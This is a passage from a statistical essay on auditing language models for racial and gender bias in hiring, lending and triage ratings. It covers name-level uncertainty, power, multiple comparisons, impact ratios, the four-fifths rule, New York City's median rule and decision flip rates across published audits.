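$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.032$$

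Adding more profiles doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the names. With 400 profiles and four runs, the less stable model had a standard error of 0.021 and an interval from +0.01 to +0.09. Including the uncertainty from the names raises the standard error to 0.038 and widens the interval, which then runs from −0.02 to +0.12. The shift is therefore significant only for these ten names, and the test doesn't show that it extends to the groups they represent.

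*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests judged by a language model. Collecting more questions reduces the error from sampling questions, but not the error from the choice of judge. In simulations from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the interval narrows as the number of items grows, but the estimate still contains the omitted error, so the interval misses the true value more often.

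How much this matters depends on how much names in the same group really differ, and the evidence is mixed. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a study of human employers, found that a name's race and sex explained nearly all of the variation in how often employers contacted applicants. For language models, Vohra and Ravikiran estimate the differences among names in the same group at 0.004 standard deviations, or about 0.005 rating points. With their ten names per race, these differences would add a standard error of only about 0.002 points.

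Other models' scores vary more with the individual name. In Kong's search model, part of the score comes from words like "who" and "is", and race and sex explained 35% of the variation between names in that part. Randomly assigned labels would have explained about 12%, so the groups mattered, but most of the variation was between names in the same group.

The pain audit shows how a single name can create an apparent pattern. When names were the only cue, the model Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other identities higher than that of White men, by 0.03 to 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The audit used only two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, the model rated the other identities 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh.

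Auditors can check whether a few unusual names explain the gap by averaging all the ratings each name received, then comparing the five averages in one group with the five in the other. Because there are only ten averages, the gap must be at least about 2.3 standard errors to be significant, rather than about 2. If it passes both this test and the test on profiles, a few unusual names or profiles are unlikely to explain it.

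### What a published interval includes

A mixed-effects model handles profiles and names in one calculation. In its simplest form, it splits each rating into five parts:

$$\text{rating}_{pn} = \mu + \beta x_n + a_p + b_n + e_{pn}$$

Here *μ* is the average rating under White-associated names, *xₙ* is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated name, and *β* is the mean gap between the two groups. The quality of profile *p* is represented by *aₚ*, the effect particular to name *n* by *bₙ*, and all remaining variation, including variation between runs, by *e*. Statisticians call *aₚ* and *bₙ* random intercepts because each raises or lowers all the ratings of a profile or name by the same amount. The model estimates how much these two terms vary and uses those estimates to calculate the standard error of *β*.

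This form assumes that the name has the same effect on every profile. If a name helps weak applicants but not strong ones, the auditor needs a random slope, a term that lets the gap vary between profiles. Without it, the interval can be too narrow because it doesn't account for how much the average gap could change with a new set of profiles.

Published audits include different sources of variation:

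| Audit | Method | Does the interval allow the gap to vary between profiles? | Does it treat names as a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukk | Random intercept for each language model | No | No |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Random intercepts for profiles and names | No | Yes |
| Pain audit, 50 cases | One average per case | Yes | Partly |

The pain audit is rated only "partly" because it used ten names per group across 50 cases, and its analysis treats the five cases that share a name as independent.

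Lukk found a gap of +0.09 for Black claimants, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.14, which implies a standard error of about 0.023. If names within a group differed by 0.05 points, using ten names per race, as Lukk did, would add a second source of error of about 0.022, and the interval would widen to roughly +0.03 to +0.15. The advantage for Black claimants would still be significant, but the 0.05 advantage for Asian claimants would no longer be, and the advantage for Hispanic claimants would be borderline.

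The weak point in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is that it used only 12 profiles in each field. They checked that leaving out any one profile changed no main estimate by more than 0.02. But removing one of 12 profiles changes the average gap by only an eleventh of the difference between that profile's gap and the average, so a single profile's gap could still be 0.22 away from the average. If the gap typically varied by 0.1 points between profiles, the standard error for hiring would rise from 0.023 to about 0.037, and the interval would run from −0.03 to +0.12 instead of +0.002 to +0.092. They also acknowledge that their calculations don't separately account for run-to-run variation, even though two of the services they used added randomness that they couldn't control.

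### The smallest gap an audit can detect

Before collecting any ratings, an auditor can calculate whether the study is large enough. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the study would find significant with a stated probability, usually 80%:

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.80 \times \text{standard error}$$

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Because estimates scatter around the true gap, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for 80% of them to pass that threshold. For the invented audit, the minimum true gap is therefore 0.11, more than twice the observed gap.

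Turning the formula around gives the number of profiles needed to detect a chosen gap:

$$N = \left(\frac{2.80 \times \text{standard deviation of the paired differences}}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

For a gap of 0.047, the size that Vohra and Ravikiran found in hiring, the requirements vary enormously:

| Design | Standard deviation | Needed for a gap of 0.047 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired ratings | 1.32 in each group | 12,400 ratings per group |
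| Paired, less stable model, one run | 0.64 | 1,460 profiles |
| Paired, less stable model, four runs | 0.41 | 600 profiles |
| Paired, as in the invented audit | 0.39 | 540 profiles |
| Paired, very stable model | 0.30 | 320 profiles |

Detecting half the gap takes four times as many profiles. These numbers also don't account for uncertainty about the names. If names differ by 0.05 points, an audit with five names per group can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 0.09 points, even with unlimited profiles. Detecting a gap of 0.047 points would take at least 18 names per group.

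The auditor should choose the gap to use in a power calculation before seeing the data, based on how large a gap would matter in practice. Power calculated from the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value.

Vohra and Ravikiran report minimum detectable effects of 0.064 points for hiring ratings, 0.042 for lending and 0.026 for triage. If the true hiring gap is 0.047 points, only about half of studies with that precision would find it statistically significant, so two equally careful audits could easily reach opposite conclusions.

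A study with too little data also overestimates the gaps it finds significant. With a standard error of 0.023, an estimate must be more than 0.045 from zero to be significant. If the true gap were 0.02, every significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true gap. A small audit that finds a significant gap may therefore seem to contradict a larger audit with a lower estimate, even when both tested the same model behaviour.

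### Correcting for many comparisons

At the 5% level, one test in 20 gives a false alarm when no real difference exists. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 tests, covering three fields, three question formats and four comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. If none of the differences were real, the 36 tests would produce about two false alarms on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%.

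The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0014 to count as significant. The Holm correction applies that same threshold to the smallest p-value, then divides 5% by 35 for the next smallest, by 34 for the one after that, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm.

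Vohra and Ravikiran used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that the auditor declares significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{36} \times 0.05$$

That result and all those ranked above it count as significant. The smallest p-value must still be below 0.0014 to pass alone, but two p-values below 0.0028 would both pass.

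The lending gap was +0.045 with a standard error of 0.015, which puts it three standard errors from zero. Its p-value of about 0.003 would be convincing if this were the only test. But it was not significant after correcting for all 36 tests, because it was above the threshold of 0.0014 and too few of the other p-values were small enough to raise that threshold. The hiring gap's p-value, about 0.04, was much further above the threshold.

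Whether the lending gap passes also depends on which tests are counted together. Only 12 of the 36 tests involved ratings, and correcting for just those 12 would give a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042, which the lending gap meets. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their set of 36 in advance, so they were right to report that nothing passed. A reader who cares only about ratings can still treat the lending gap as moderately strong evidence, but an auditor who narrowed the set after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the correction.

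In the pain audit, the result also depended on which comparisons were corrected together. Of its 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the whole study. When the researchers instead corrected within each set of seven identities, six remained significant, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for White men.

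Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes small gaps harder to detect. With a significance threshold of 0.0014, an estimate must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, so the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.80 to about 4.04 standard errors. For Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, that is 0.093 points instead of the published 0.064. If only one of the 36 differences were real, their corrected test would probably have missed a hiring gap of 0.047 and had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting one as large as Lukk's 0.09. An auditor needs about twice as many profiles to keep the original sensitivity, but fewer if they name one main comparison in advance.

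### When many small gaps point the same way

Several statistically insignificant gaps in the same direction can look more convincing than any one of them. The largest example is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), which covers 19 language models from nine organisations. Törnberg inserted 200 first names into 211 short self-introductions and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. The models gave about four million answers.

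For aggression, 18 of the 19 models gave more yes answers when the name was Black-associated. The average gap was 0.012, or 12 more yes answers per thousand, which isn't directly comparable with 0.012 points on a five-point scale. Only one model's gap was statistically significant after correction for 2,964 tests.

If the models were independent and had no real tendency, at least 18 of the 19 would lean the same way in only about one in 13,000 studies. But they were all tested on the same texts and names, and many were probably trained on similar data. If chance errors were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models, the number of models leaning a given way would be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19. Four of those 20 counts (0, 1, 18 and 19) put at least 18 models on the same side, so agreement this strong would occur 20% of the time.

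Törnberg's names show how such a shared error could arise. The list for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie, Mable and Harriet, which may suggest an older person. The Arab list includes Arlene, Shari and Rajesh. If one model associates age with certain traits, other models may well do so too, and their ratings would then all shift in the same direction for a reason other than race. Törnberg's significance tests treat each pair of texts as independent, so they don't account for the reuse of names and texts.

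The agreement still has some value because it shows that the gap does not come from one unusual model, which significance alone cannot show. For example, one model was significantly more likely to rate people with Arab names as drug users, but only two of the 19 models had a gap in that direction. Some patterns are also stronger than the one for aggression. Black-associated names lowered ratings of self-discipline in 18 models, by 0.060 on average, and seven of those gaps were significant on their own. All 19 models rated the same names as more hireable, so with self-discipline ratings falling, the models weren't simply giving Black-associated names higher ratings on every trait.

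Agreement between audits is much stronger evidence when they share fewer names and texts. Repeating Törnberg's study with new names and new texts would provide stronger evidence than running another 19 models on the old questions. Agreement across groups can be even weaker evidence if every group is compared with the same reference. In the pain audit, one low-scoring White name was enough to make seven identities look favoured.

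Vohra and Ravikiran have too few results to rule out chance by counting how many gaps are positive. Four of their five models favoured Black-associated names in hiring, but five coin tosses would give at least four matching results 38% of the time. The gaps were positive in all three fields, but three gaps would share the same sign by chance 25% of the time, and the triage gap was only +0.003.

Averaging the gaps uses more information than counting their signs. The mean gap over hiring, lending and triage is +0.032. If the three estimates were independent, its standard error would be 0.010 and the p-value about 0.001, which suggests a small overall advantage for Black-associated names. But the fields share the same names and models, and nobody planned this test in advance. If names differed by 0.05 points and those differences were the same in every field, the standard error would rise to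 about 0.024 and the result would no longer be significant. Vohra and Ravikiran's much smaller estimate of the differences between names makes that less likely, so the combined result is worth testing in a new study designed for that purpose.

### The largest gap among several groups

Many audits compare more than two groups and report the difference between the highest and lowest average. That number is never negative, and chance alone makes it larger as the number of groups grows. Suppose all groups have the same true average, and each measured average has an independent standard error of 0.02:

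| Number of groups | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 0.057 |

In an audit of four races and two sexes, the largest gap between any two of the eight groups would average about 0.057 even if names had no effect on the ratings. The threshold for significance in the usual two-group test is 0.055 here, so applying it to the largest gap would give a false positive about half the time. A test based on the studentized range, which is designed for the largest gap among several groups, has a threshold of 0.086.

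When the groups share the same profiles, profile quality cancels out, so the 0.02 should include only the errors that differ between groups.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the same problem affects other common summaries, including the average distance from the overall mean. It also showed that bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds more noise. In simulations with 100 groups that had identical true scores, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the correct value of zero.

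Vohra and Ravikiran compared the advantage of being listed first with the largest of 12 demographic differences in their rankings. Being listed first had the larger effect by 0.045 standard deviations, but the bootstrap interval for the gap ran from −0.167 to +0.057, mostly below zero. They explain that resampling inflates the largest demographic difference, which pushes the whole interval down.

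Lum and colleagues recommend estimating how much the groups truly vary and subtracting the part that noise would produce:

$$\text{true variance between groups} \approx \text{variance of the measured averages} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

If eight group averages have a standard deviation of 0.025 and each has a standard error of 0.02, the estimated true variance between groups is 0.025² − 0.02² = 0.000225, or a standard deviation of 0.015. A negative estimate is set to zero. A bootstrap interval for this estimate needs a second correction because bootstrapping adds its own noise. With that correction, at least 99% of the intervals included zero in simulations where the groups were identical.

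Scores that average absolute gaps have the same bias. Lukk ranks 14 models by the average size of their standardized demographic differences, ignoring direction, with scores from 0.03 to 0.08. A score of 0.03 may therefore be mostly noise, and so may small differences between models' scores.

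## What a small shift does to decisions about people

We can be confident that a gap of 0.05 isn't due to chance and still not know how many people get a different decision. If an employer interviews everyone the model rates 4 or higher, a shift in someone's rating changes the decision only if it crosses that cut-off.

### The same gap at different cut-offs

The mean gap adds up the differences at all four steps of the scale, but a cut-off uses only one of them, so the same mean gap can go with very different selection rates. Auditors compare the rates with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Each of these cases has a mean gap of 0.05:

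| Where the gap falls | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All at the cut-off, half of applicants pass | 55% and 50% | 0.91 |
| All at the cut-off, few applicants pass | 10% and 5% | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly over the four steps | 10% and 8.75% | 0.875 |
| None at the cut-off | 10% and 10% | 1.00 |

When the whole gap falls at the cut-off, the favoured group gets five more interviews per 100 applicants. That is a modest advantage if half the applicants would pass anyway, but it doubles an applicant's chances if only one in 20 would.

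In the invented audit, the impact ratio is 1.00 at a cut-off of 2, 0.99 at 3, and 0.94 at both 4 and 5. These ratios are as uncertain as the gap itself. Even the 0.50 in the table would be weak evidence from 100 profiles, because if five applicants crossed the cut-off in one direction and none in the other, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.06.

The mean gap doesn't set an upper limit on the selection gap either. In an earlier example, the share of applicants rated 4 or more rose by 8 percentage points while the share rated 5 fell by 3, which gave a mean gap of +0.05. An employer with a cut-off of 4 would see a selection gap of 8 percentage points. With a cut-off of 5, the group with the higher average would get fewer interviews.

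Gaebler and colleagues saw a reversal like this when they applied three cut-offs to GPT-3.5's ratings of real, unaltered applications. At a cut-off of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. At 4 it selected White applicants more often, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and real applicants differ in more than their names, so the result is not evidence that names caused the reversal. But an auditor who tried only one cut-off would have reported just one of these three patterns.

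The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or failures. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other pass, the impact ratio is about 0.95, which looks harmless, but the second group is twice as likely to fail (10% versus 5%). Publishing both selection rates lets readers work out either comparison.

### Ranked lists and ties

Many employers have a fixed number of interviews to offer instead of a fixed cut-off rating. They interview the highest-rated applicants first, which on a five-point scale means choosing among many people with the same rating.

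Treat the 200 ratings in the invented audit as 200 separate applicants, 100 from each group, competing for 60 interviews. The model gave 31 fives and 72 fours. Everyone with a 5 gets an interview, which leaves 29 places for 72 people with a 4:

| How the employer chooses among the fours | White-associated names | Black-associated names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.1 | 30.9 | 0.94 |
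| White-associated names first | 44 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Black-associated names first | 15 | 45 | 0.33 |

Few employers would deliberately break ties by race, so the last two rows are extremes. But an employer might break ties by application date or distance from the office, and either could be related to race. The choice of tie-break can therefore matter far more than the gap in ratings, and a name audit that compares only ratings will not detect its effect.

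A finer score can also break ties. In the earlier example of token probabilities, one profile had expected scores of 3.80 and 3.85 under two names, and its most likely rating was 4 under both. If the two versions competed for the last interview and the employer sorted by expected score, the version with 3.85 would always get it. A difference too small to change the rating would then decide who gets the interview, but only between applicants with nearly equal scores.

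Asking the model to compare the tied applicants creates a different problem, because the order of the résumés can affect its choice. In *Can AI Judge You?*, four models chose between a stronger and a weaker résumé, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an employer's software lists applicants in a fixed order, the preference for the second résumé could easily outweigh a small effect of names.

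### The four-fifths rule

The best-known American benchmark for impact ratios is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher rate as such evidence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A mean gap of 0.05 can produce selection rates of 55% and 50%, which pass the rule, or 10% and 5%, which fail it.

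The guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 boundary. Smaller differences may still count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". For language models, practical significance matters more, because a large audit can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. Larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

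Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object to computer scientists' use of the rule to measure legal compliance. They point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that as a test it is crude, often flagging harmless practices and missing ones that deserve scrutiny. The rule also concerns the selection rates of real applicants, so an impact ratio of 0.94 from a name audit cannot show that an employer's hiring would satisfy the guidelines.

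The guidelines may not last. In July 2026, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, planned to rescind them, though it described the agenda as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. *The Big Ten*, a commentary by the law firm Constangy, notes that the agenda lists the rescission as a final rule. By October, the agency had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, adds that the EEOC has closed investigations into disparate impact claims.

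Rescinding the guidelines would remove the federal text behind the four-fifths rule, but workers could still sue under the statute's own provision on disparate impact. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

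### New York City's median rule

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools and to publish impact ratios by race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues explain that the law does not require employers to act if an audit finds a disparity, and that it leaves employers to decide whether the law covers them.

For a tool that selects people, the ratio compares selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules use a scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. The impact ratio is then

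$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{share of the highest-scoring group above the median}}$$

A rule that counts the applicants rated above the median works well for scores with many possible values, because about half of the sample is above the median. On a five-point scale, a large share of the applicants may have exactly the median rating, and the rule counts none of them.

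In the invented audit, the median of all 200 ratings is 4. Only ratings of 5 are above it, so the scoring rates are 15% and 16% and their ratio is 0.94. The largest difference between the groups, at the step from 3 to 4, does not affect that ratio.

The ratio can also jump when a single rating changes. Suppose that 50 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants get a 4 or a 5, including 5 White and 10 Black applicants who get a 5. Half of the 200 ratings are 3 or lower, so the median is 3.5, both scoring rates are 50% and the ratio is 1.00. If one White applicant's rating then rises from 3 to 4, the median becomes 4 and only ratings of 5 are above it. The scoring rates become 5% and 10%, and the ratio drops to 0.50 because one person in the less favoured group got a better rating.

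If more than half of the applicants get a 5, the median is 5 and nobody can score above it, so both scoring rates are zero and their ratio is undefined. A model that gives the top score as often as GPT-5-mini did on the scale from 0 to 5 would produce this result. An auditor of a five-point tool can avoid these problems by also reporting the selection rate at every cut-off, starting with the one the employer uses.

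### Audits that measured decisions

Some audits measure decisions directly. In the yes-or-no callback test by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap in OpenAI's models shrank and changed direction:

| Model | Release | Callback gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 in favour of White-associated names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black-associated names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No clear gap (0.14 in favour of Black-associated names) |

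The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo runs from 1.82 to 2.43. The White-associated applicant alone got a callback in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and the Black-associated applicant alone in 443. Both applicants got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs. Gao and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and treated every answer as fixed, though hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at that setting. This variation could account for some of the 1,396 mismatched pairs, but it would favor each applicant about equally, so it could not explain a ratio of more than two to one.

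The results for sex show that a given gap lowers the impact ratio more when the overall selection rate is low. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for about 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio is about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes for only about 25%, and its ratio is about 0.79, just below four-fifths. At GPT-3.5-turbo's selection rate, a 5.80-point gap would have given a ratio of about 0.94.

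An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, measured scores first and then worked out the decisions. They had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names, experience, education and skills assigned at random. They then calculated who would pass at cut-offs from 60 to 85. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, the differences from White men were:

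| Group | Average score | Chance of passing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

The penalty for Black men is equivalent to 0.012 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about a quarter of the gap in the invented audit, yet they lost 14 places per 1,000 applicants. This happened because GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five, so the average drop of a third of a point in the original scores typically came from a few people dropping five points or more, some of whom fell below 80. The table also shows that averages are a poor guide to selection. Black women's advantage was 70% larger than White women's in average score but only about 20% larger in passing.

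All of these differences would easily pass the four-fifths rule. If 35% of White men reached the cut-off, the ratio of the rate for Black men to the rate for Black women, the groups furthest apart, would be about 0.92. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, extends the work to five models. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. The differences found in GPT-3.5 could affect about 150,000 Black men in the US labour force, according to the summary. The total would be that large only if employers across the country screened with similar models and cut-offs, but it shows how a penalty of 1.4 points adds up when many employers use the same tool.

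Gao and colleagues' audit found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while An and colleagues' audit found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The audits differed in their résumés, names, prompts and effective cut-offs. A small shift in ratings changes the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off, who are among the weakest when 91% of applicants pass and fairly strong when 35% pass. A model could favour men among the weakest applicants and women among the fairly strong ones, but neither audit tested this.

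A yes-or-no question also leaves the cut-off to the model, and that cut-off may be very lenient. In *Can AI Judge You?*, MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When they asked for a decision instead, it shortlisted both versions every time. An auditor who had asked only for decisions would have missed the 12.5-point drop. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so a cut-off that suits one model may be wrong for another.

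### Opposite effects that cancel out

An average difference near zero can combine a penalty for some people with an advantage for others. An and colleagues found that Black applicants overall scored only 0.074 points below White applicants, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. But that figure is the average of two opposite differences, since Black men scored 0.303 points below White men and Black women scored 0.156 points above White women. An audit that reported race and sex separately would have almost entirely missed the penalty for Black men.

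Effects can cancel across jobs too. Suppose a tool screens 100 White and 100 Black applicants for each of two jobs:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Office | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

A Black applicant for the office job gains nothing from the tool's preference for Black applicants in the warehouse.

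Researchers at Stanford University found this pattern in a hiring tool that many employers use. The tool had no adverse impact when they pooled all its recommendations, but it did in many individual positions, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the tool disadvantaged their group. If the tool had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have moved forward. The applicants were real people, so the study measured adverse impact and not the effect of names.

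The same study examined many employers' reliance on one vendor, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Pymetrics. The tool gives the same answer each time it assesses the same applicant, so its rejections overlap, and a small disadvantage can fall repeatedly on the same people. An applicant would have to apply for at least 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

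Checking each job separately can raise false alarms, because small groups produce extreme impact ratios by chance. If a job has 20 applicants from each of two groups and everyone has a 50% chance of selection, the impact ratio will be below 0.8 about 46% of the time. An auditor who splits the data by job must correct for multiple comparisons or have a way to separate real variation between jobs from noise.

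### Large changes in a few cases

Names can also change individual outcomes without favouring any group. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring systems in which one model summarises a résumé and another judges the summary. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, with each résumé shown under eight names representing different combinations of race and sex. The first three sentences of every summary described the applicant's experience, and the fourth explained how that experience suited the job.

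Two judge models then rated applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They saw the original résumé, the whole summary or only the fourth sentence. Nghiem and colleagues calculated how often two names on the same application landed on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6. The results for summaries written by the model Gemma were:

| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
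|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges were given the résumés. With only the fourth sentence, that pattern vanished for GPT-4o-mini and became negligible for Gemma, but more decisions flipped. The spread across the eight names was two points or more for 14% of applications with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 21% with Gemma, while the typical change stayed near zero. An auditor who looked only at group averages would prefer the fourth sentence to the résumé, even though it made an applicant's result depend more on which version the judge was given.

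These flip rates don't show that the names caused the changes, because the table doesn't include how often the judges' decisions change when the name stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues did measure this kind of variation in the wording of the fourth sentence, by generating every summary twice. Among the applications where changing the name greatly altered how subjective the sentence was, or how much initiative it credited to the applicant, 72% to 88% also changed greatly when the name stayed the same. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%.

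Most of the large changes therefore happened in applications that were already unstable. Names did not clearly cause the remaining 12% to 28% either, since two runs can agree by chance even when a third would differ. Nghiem and colleagues do find that changing the name produced large changes more often than rerunning the prompt did in the three open models, while GPT-4o-mini stayed near its noise level. They suggest running each application twice under its own name and sending the unstable ones to a person. That would catch about three quarters of the high-risk cases without needing to know an applicant's race.

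*Can AI Judge You?* offers more dramatic examples. Its researchers put 80 Indian names on each résumé to compare surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. They found no significant overall difference, but a search through the results turned up large differences between individual names on the same weakened résumé:

| Model and job | Protected-group surname | Other surname |
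|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, software engineer | Pooja Nadar, 55 | Pooja Duraisamy, 78 |
| DeepSeek, orthopaedic surgeon | Rahul Damor, 30 | Rahul Tiwari, 70 |
| Nemotron, senior lawyer | Sneha Yadav, 78 | Sneha Jha, 55 |

A difference of 23 points could easily change a decision. GPT-OSS-120B's scores best matched its own shortlisting decisions at a cut-off of 73, which Duraisamy would pass and Nadar would not. But both scored 85 on the complete résumé, and the lawyer example has the same two scores with the advantage reversed.

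Random variation between runs could explain gaps this large. The researchers called each model 20 times for the résumés without names, but they don't report how much scores varied between runs for the named versions. If names had no effect and a model's score for one résumé had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, then with one score for each of 80 names, the highest and lowest would differ by about 24 points on average. The examples also come from a search across many jobs, résumés and models, which makes extreme pairs easier to find.

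The scores may have jumped because the model sometimes failed to account for a missing qualification. For the software job, removing the evidence of database skills lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points on average, close to the difference between Nadar and Duraisamy. If the model lowered the score for missing evidence in one run but not the other, the surname might have had no effect.

Even when there is no overall effect across models, one model can still rate groups differently. In a parallel test with names from American data, Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Nemotron had 29 significant differences between groups and the other three models had none, so averaging all four would have made Nemotron's differences look smaller.

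An auditor can check whether a large gap between two scores is just noise by scoring the same résumé 20 more times under each name. The original scores are left out because the auditor picked them for being far apart. If Nadar's new scores stay near 55 and Duraisamy's near 78, the name affects the score for that résumé. If both sets scatter between 55 and 78, the model is unreliable for that applicant under any name.

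## Deciding how large a difference must be to matter

Two people can agree that a name raises a model's average rating by 0.05 points and still disagree about whether the model is biased. One may think any effect of race is wrong, while the other wants to know whether the effect changes anyone's outcome. More data can't settle that dispute, but auditors have to take a position on it before they can say whether a system passed.

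### Two views of a tiny effect

On the strict view, a model that rates the same application differently because of the race a name suggests is engaging in disparate treatment, however small the gap. The size of the gap affects only the remedy. An employer who paid Black workers one cent an hour less would be discriminating, even if the workers never noticed.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, build this view into their definition of bias. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in sentences that already contained enough evidence to answer the question, such as whether a government's promise was credible. The name should make no difference to the answer, so they count any systematic change it causes as bias.

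On the lenient view, a gap that changes almost no outcome is negligible. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) tested for gender bias in models that fill in missing words. They classified a statistically significant result as "unbiased" if gender explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for outcomes that nobody wants, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models chose the man 51.3% of the time, which was statistically significant across 23,991 decisions, but Rozado calls the effect "mostly inconsequential".

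Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) write in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* that an exam may be unfair if scores differ consistently between groups for reasons unrelated to the skill it tests. They say testers must investigate such differences when they are large enough to have practical consequences.

The strict view is hard to apply in practice because different names consist of different tokens, so swapping one for another almost always changes the model's probabilities, if only in the fifth decimal place. The true gap between two sets of names is therefore almost never exactly zero, and a large enough audit would fail almost every model. No audit could clear a model either, because even a very narrow confidence interval around zero includes some small gaps. Someone who holds the strict view still has to decide how small a gap must be before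 the auditor can stop looking.

### Millions of decisions and irrelevant details

The lenient view looks weakest when a system judges many people. In Rozado's test, the models picked 13 more men per 1,000 decisions than an even split. Over a million decisions, 13,000 more men would lose a job, a home or something else they wanted to keep. A defender of the lenient view can reply that each man's risk rose by only 1.3 percentage points, however many people the system judges. Both figures are correct, and deciding which matters more is a moral judgment.

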